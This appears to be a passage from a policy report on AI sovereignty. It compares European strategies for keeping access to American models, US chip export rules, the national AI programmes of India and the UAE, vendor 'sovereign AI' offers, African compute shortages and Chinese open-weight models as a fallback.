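*Europe 2031* and Anton Leicht, a researcher on the politics of AI, favour a bargain in which Europe offers energy, sites for data centres and industrial know-how in return for access to American models. They argue that Europe is unlikely to catch up with the leading American developers soon, so it should give the US reasons not to cut it off. An American company that trains or runs its models on European electricity would have a reason to oppose the next order. But a company's opposition would not be enough to enforce the bargain. In June the developer opposed the order and still complied within hours. A bargain would therefore have to bind the US government,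 and so far the EU has only been able to ask that government for access.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist and a leading figure in the EuroStack campaign for European digital infrastructure, wants Europe to build its own technology and buy it. On this view, European suppliers are small because they lack customers, and governments are best placed to change that. The American contracts of the 2010s are a good precedent. Regular orders would let a European cloud company add the services it lacks, which would then attract private buyers. CADA partly follows this approach through joint purchasing and extra computing time for frontier AI projects that involve at least three member states. But its preference for European content is deliberately small, and the computing time depends on available capacity. Buying European could also leave public services with worse tools for years, and the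 suppliers might never catch up.

US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg wants allies to stay within a supply chain led by the United States. He is the main architect of Pax Silica, which the EU joined in June. The case for this approach is that no ally makes every component itself, and separate national versions would be very expensive and might leave all the allies weaker against China. This argument is serious on cost but less convincing as protection against cut-offs, because Europe would have to rely on the US government, which issued the June order.

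These strategies differ most over how much the newest models matter to the economy. If a model that is a year behind can do nearly all the useful work, Europe gives up fairly little by following Caffarra's approach. A tax office that sorts letters, for example, loses very little by using last year's model. But if the best models soon do much of the research, engineering and software development in competing countries, a year's delay could cause European companies to lose whole markets, and the loss might grow as better models help to build their successors. Access would then be worth a great deal, and Leicht's bargain or Helberg's alliance would become much more attractive.

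In June, many customers could fall back on an older model, which suggests that the newest one is a convenience for much office work. In cyberdefence, however, nothing else could replace Mythos 5. The need for the newest models probably varies by task, so a government could reasonably buy European services for its records and routine work while negotiating access to the few models that have no substitute.

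Leicht and Helberg agree that American models matter, but they disagree on whether Europe needs leverage to keep access to them. The answer depends on how much one trusts Washington. CADA's conditions for approved countries could test that trust. The Commission could offer American companies access to level 3 contracts if the United States legally gave up its power to disrupt their services to Europe. The offer may be too small to persuade Washington, because levels 3 and 4 together make up only about a tenth of public uses.

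## Chip controls and national AI programmes in India, the Gulf and Africa

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Because of the sanctions, the American company Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email, Teams accounts and other services. According to S&P Global, Nayara, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity, also lost access to some of its own data.

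Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction. WorldECR (2025) reports that its petition relied on India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act and accused Microsoft of breach of contract. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. According to Rediff (2025), the court then recorded that the immediate grievance was resolved and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. Nayara described this as a result in its favour, but the court never had to decide whether Microsoft may apply EU sanctions to a customer in India.

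Microsoft did not explain its reasoning. ThePrint reports that when the company restored the services, a spokesperson said only that it was committed to its customers "in India and worldwide". The most likely explanation is caution, since EU sanctions apply to business that companies do inside the EU, where Microsoft has subsidiaries, staff and data centres.

The suspension itself probably did only modest damage. Nayara did cut output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. It is more worrying for India that good relations with Washington would not have helped. A global supplier has to obey the government of every place where it does much business, so its customers are exposed to all of those governments. CADA's second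 assurance level would protect European public bodies from foreign sanctions that the EU does not recognise, but Nayara had no such protection from European sanctions.

### How US chip rules sort states

For AI chips, the government that matters most is still the American one. In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* explains. The rule divided the world into three tiers:

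- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India and all the Gulf monarchies, faced a national cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Small orders did not count towards it, and approved data-centre companies could go above it.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were to get almost nothing.

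India's position was a surprise because the country had not needed a licence for these chips before. The rule also favoured foreign owners. An American hyperscaler with the right approval could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in a single middle-tier country without it counting towards that country's cap, while a local company had to apply for a separate, smaller allowance.

The caps never took effect because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was withdrawing the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It replaced the tiers with negotiation, and agreed a technology deal with the United Arab Emirates that same month. In July President Trump ordered an export programme to promote packages of American chips, cloud services and models abroad. CSET,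 a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a "full-stack" strategy. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, the UAE's main AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

The rules now in force date from 19 November 2026, three days after the government first made them public. They formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule and restore the older licence requirements for countries in certain risk groups (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in those groups but India is not, so most Indian buyers again need no licence. The rules add Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place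 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

In those five countries, qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Microsoft can therefore generally equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian state company has to apply for one. The exemption may help against smuggling, but it makes renting from a hyperscaler easier than building a sovereign AI programme.

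Another part of the new rules applies in every country, including India. Sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is small for an AI data centre. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after delivery. For example, an Indian company that buys Nvidia chips for local hospitals may need US permission to later rent a thousand of them to a Chinese firm, even though it owns the chips.

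### India and the United Arab Emirates

A country can host AI data centres without controlling them. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared national policies with countries' actual positions in the AI supply chain. They recorded what a country's companies do separately from what happens on its soil, and caution that neither gives the government control. The difference matters in India and the UAE, which have built their programmes in very different ways.

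In March 2024 India's cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, with a little under half for compute. Private data-centre companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the bill when Indian start-ups and researchers rent them. By the end of 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 chips, mostly Nvidia's, for less than a dollar an hour each, and in February 2026 the government announced another 20,000.

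Those sums are small compared with what American companies are spending in India. In December 2025 Microsoft alone promised $17.5 billion over four years, fourteen times the mission's budget. The investment research firm Sacra notes in *From Infrastructure to Intelligence Sovereignty* that DigiLocker, the government's digital document wallet, and CoWIN, its vaccination system, run on Amazon's cloud.

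The UAE's largest AI project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use about 40% as much power as all the EU's data centres used in 2025. G42 is building a one-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Microsoft has separately committed $15.2 billion to the country between 2023 and 2029, including a stake in G42.

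| | IndiaAI Mission | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | Private Indian companies | G42 at the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Who designs the chips | Mostly Nvidia | Mostly Nvidia |
| Who runs the cloud | Indian companies for the subsidised chips | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE; G42's subsidiary Core42 and Microsoft for much else |
| Whose models | Sarvam and other Indian developers | OpenAI, plus the Emirati open-weight Falcon models |

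If the US government cut off India's supply of American technology, Indian companies could still run the subsidised chips. They could also still use the models from Sarvam, the start-up that India's IT ministry chose to build the country's first home-grown foundation model. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a 105-billion-parameter model trained from scratch in India. It is about one twenty-seventh the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and much less capable, but at half a byte per parameter it fits in the memory of a single H100, so a hospital could run it on site. India would immediately lose access to American hosted models and to any public services that had no copy outside Amazon's cloud. It would also have no good source of chips for training the next Sarvam model.

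In the UAE, a refusal would do more damage on the first day. OpenAI and Oracle would have to stop serving their customers from Stargate UAE, and G42 would still have the chips but not the models they were meant to run. The Falcon models, which a government research institute in Abu Dhabi develops, would still work. G42 could perhaps run them on the idle chips, if its engineers could take over the system from the two American companies.

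The UAE has tried to make such a refusal unlikely. In July 2026 the US government gave it terms that no other Gulf state has. Under the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies can now buy advanced chips without a licence. The rule's preamble mentions Emirati help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Leicht recommends a similar bargain for Europe, trading energy, money and military cooperation for access.

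Two Emirati AI companies are on the approved list, but unless they become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to stay on it. State-owned companies don't qualify just because the government does. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes a wide gap between the announced policy and the legal text on chips, because every Emirati buyer that is not on the list still needs a licence. An Emirati company that became American would probably have better access to chips and more influence in Washington, but it would also have to obey US orders directly, even though the programme is meant to put AI under national control.

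India has not had to make that trade. It was the first country the United States named a Major Defense Partner, and the UAE became the second in 2024. The designation does not by itself permit exports, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). India's easier access comes from its place in the US export rules, which Washington changed to India's disadvantage in January 2025 and could change again.

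### Sovereignty as a product

Governments buy much of their "sovereign" AI from the companies they worry about depending on. In the July 2026 Stanford HAI study mentioned earlier, Meinhardt and colleagues used public announcements and press reports to survey the offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and, more selectively, those of smaller companies. To exclude ordinary sales, they counted an Nvidia project only if the company or its partner called it an "AI factory", a ready-made data centre for AI. They counted a country for OpenAI only if it was part of one of the company's named country programmes.

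Meinhardt and colleagues found AI factories in 25 countries and 18 OpenAI partnerships, about half of which are tied to Stargate data centres. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. The study concludes that these offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". A country that builds on Nvidia's whole package would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to another chipmaker. OpenAI adapts its models to local languages, but customers cannot inspect or retrain them independently. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that such an order would apply to them. OpenAI has also shelved its British Stargate project without any government telling it to.

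The evidence comes from announcements, so it shows what companies sell but little about how the systems perform. Nobody has tested how an AI factory in Ecuador would function after a cut-off. Stanford HAI also takes money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author advises Google. The study's verdict on the products is less favourable than a sponsor might have hoped, which makes that part more believable. Its advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the sponsors better, but it may still be right.

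The vendors have a reasonable case. Their projects have given local developers access to chips they previously had to queue for, and they keep records inside the country. OpenAI argues that most countries cannot build a competitive model and should instead want access to one that is well adapted to their needs. Hyperscalers can also supply the same computing capacity faster and more cheaply than a government starting from scratch, according to Quartz.

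The best protection US cloud providers offer against a cut-off is software that works without a connection to the supplier. Microsoft now sells versions of its email and document servers that run entirely on the customer's premises, and Foundry Local, which runs large AI models on the customer's own machines. A justice ministry using these could still read its files after Washington ordered a cut-off. It would still need Microsoft for security patches and Nvidia for replacement chips, so the protection would be temporary, though it could possibly last years. For many governments that is worth paying for, and it is much more protection than they get from a local data centre that is still run from the United States.

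### States with little compute

Most African governments have much less AI computing capacity to protect. Researchers at the University of Oxford found AI data centres in only about 32 countries in 2025, and those in Africa are concentrated in South Africa. A ministry in Malawi or Niger that wants to use a large model has to rent computing capacity from abroad, usually from an American company.

The obvious remedy is for several small countries to share a cluster that would stand idle in just one. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, then about 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The total of about 15,000 would still be fewer than India offered at the end of 2025, although Africa has about as many people. A Malawian ministry that used the South African cluster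 would also depend on two governments, since either South Africa or the United States could restrict the service. Even so, a second supplier under a different government is useful if the first one fails.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is trying another approach with the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation whose technology spreads software across many independently owned computers. *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they announced trials in five countries, probably in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Each government proposes a problem. One possible project would use AI to analyse scans from about 200,000 patients while the data stays under government control. UNDP plans to judge the trials on cost, ease of use and whether officials want to expand them. It should also test what still runs when the organisers disconnect the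 main supplier, since DFINITY's founder sells the technology with warnings of a "kill switch".

African researchers have often been more concerned with who shapes the technology than with losing access to it. Language is a large part of this concern. In 2020 Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, published translation benchmarks for more than thirty African languages, built with hundreds of volunteers. Its members argued that computers handle these languages badly not only because data is scarce but also because the people who speak them have been left out of the research. A clinic in Kano has little use for a model that doesn't work in Hausa, even if its access to the model is secure. Nigeria's government has since worked with the start-up Awarri on N-ATLAS, an open model for Nigerian languages, which they built on Meta's Llama.

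In her 2020 essay *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that foreign companies collect African data and sell back finished products that fit African problems poorly. This crowds out local developers, she argues, and leaves the continent dependent on Western software. Meinhardt and colleagues note that countries short of capital may offer OpenAI good local data in return for access, as Iceland did to help preserve its language. Iceland is rich enough to have refused, but a poorer government negotiating for its first chips may not feel that it can. Once a company has trained a model on the data, it is very hard to take the data back.

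Governments also face pressure to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. G42, which used to buy from Huawei, removed its Chinese equipment to keep its access to American chips. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that "we cannot work with both sides". The UAE had the money to replace the equipment, but many African telecoms networks run on Huawei equipment that their owners could not easily afford to replace. The new US rule on Chinese customers adds to the pressure, because a data centre in Nairobi that needs Chinese tenants to cover its costs could lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

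### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

A government can use a Chinese model without depending on a Chinese supplier if it downloads the model and runs it itself, because no one can take back the copy. The November rule restricts computing power provided to Chinese companies, so it shouldn't affect a Kenyan ministry that runs Kimi K3 on its own Nvidia chips for its own staff. The rule could apply if the ministry rented those chips to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made the model.

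The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading American ones, so switching to them would probably disrupt most of a state's office work less than losing email would. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, but users can partly undo this with further training.

A shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle. Each copy of Kimi K3 takes up eighteen H100s, so India's subsidised pool could hold about two thousand copies, and Cassava's first 3,000 chips about 160, if they did nothing else. A country with no AI data centre would have to rent machines from the same foreign companies the fallback is meant to replace, or use a much smaller model.

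New versions could also stop being released. Moonshot AI or Alibaba could decide to sell only hosted access because it earns more, or the Chinese government could restrict exports of the strongest models. A copy that is six months behind when a state downloads it would be two and a half years behind two years later, which is a very large gap at the current pace of progress. American and European companies also publish open-weight models and might fill that gap, though the American models could come under US export controls. A state that relies on this fallback should therefore download each good model as it appears, from more than one country, and keep staff who can run it.
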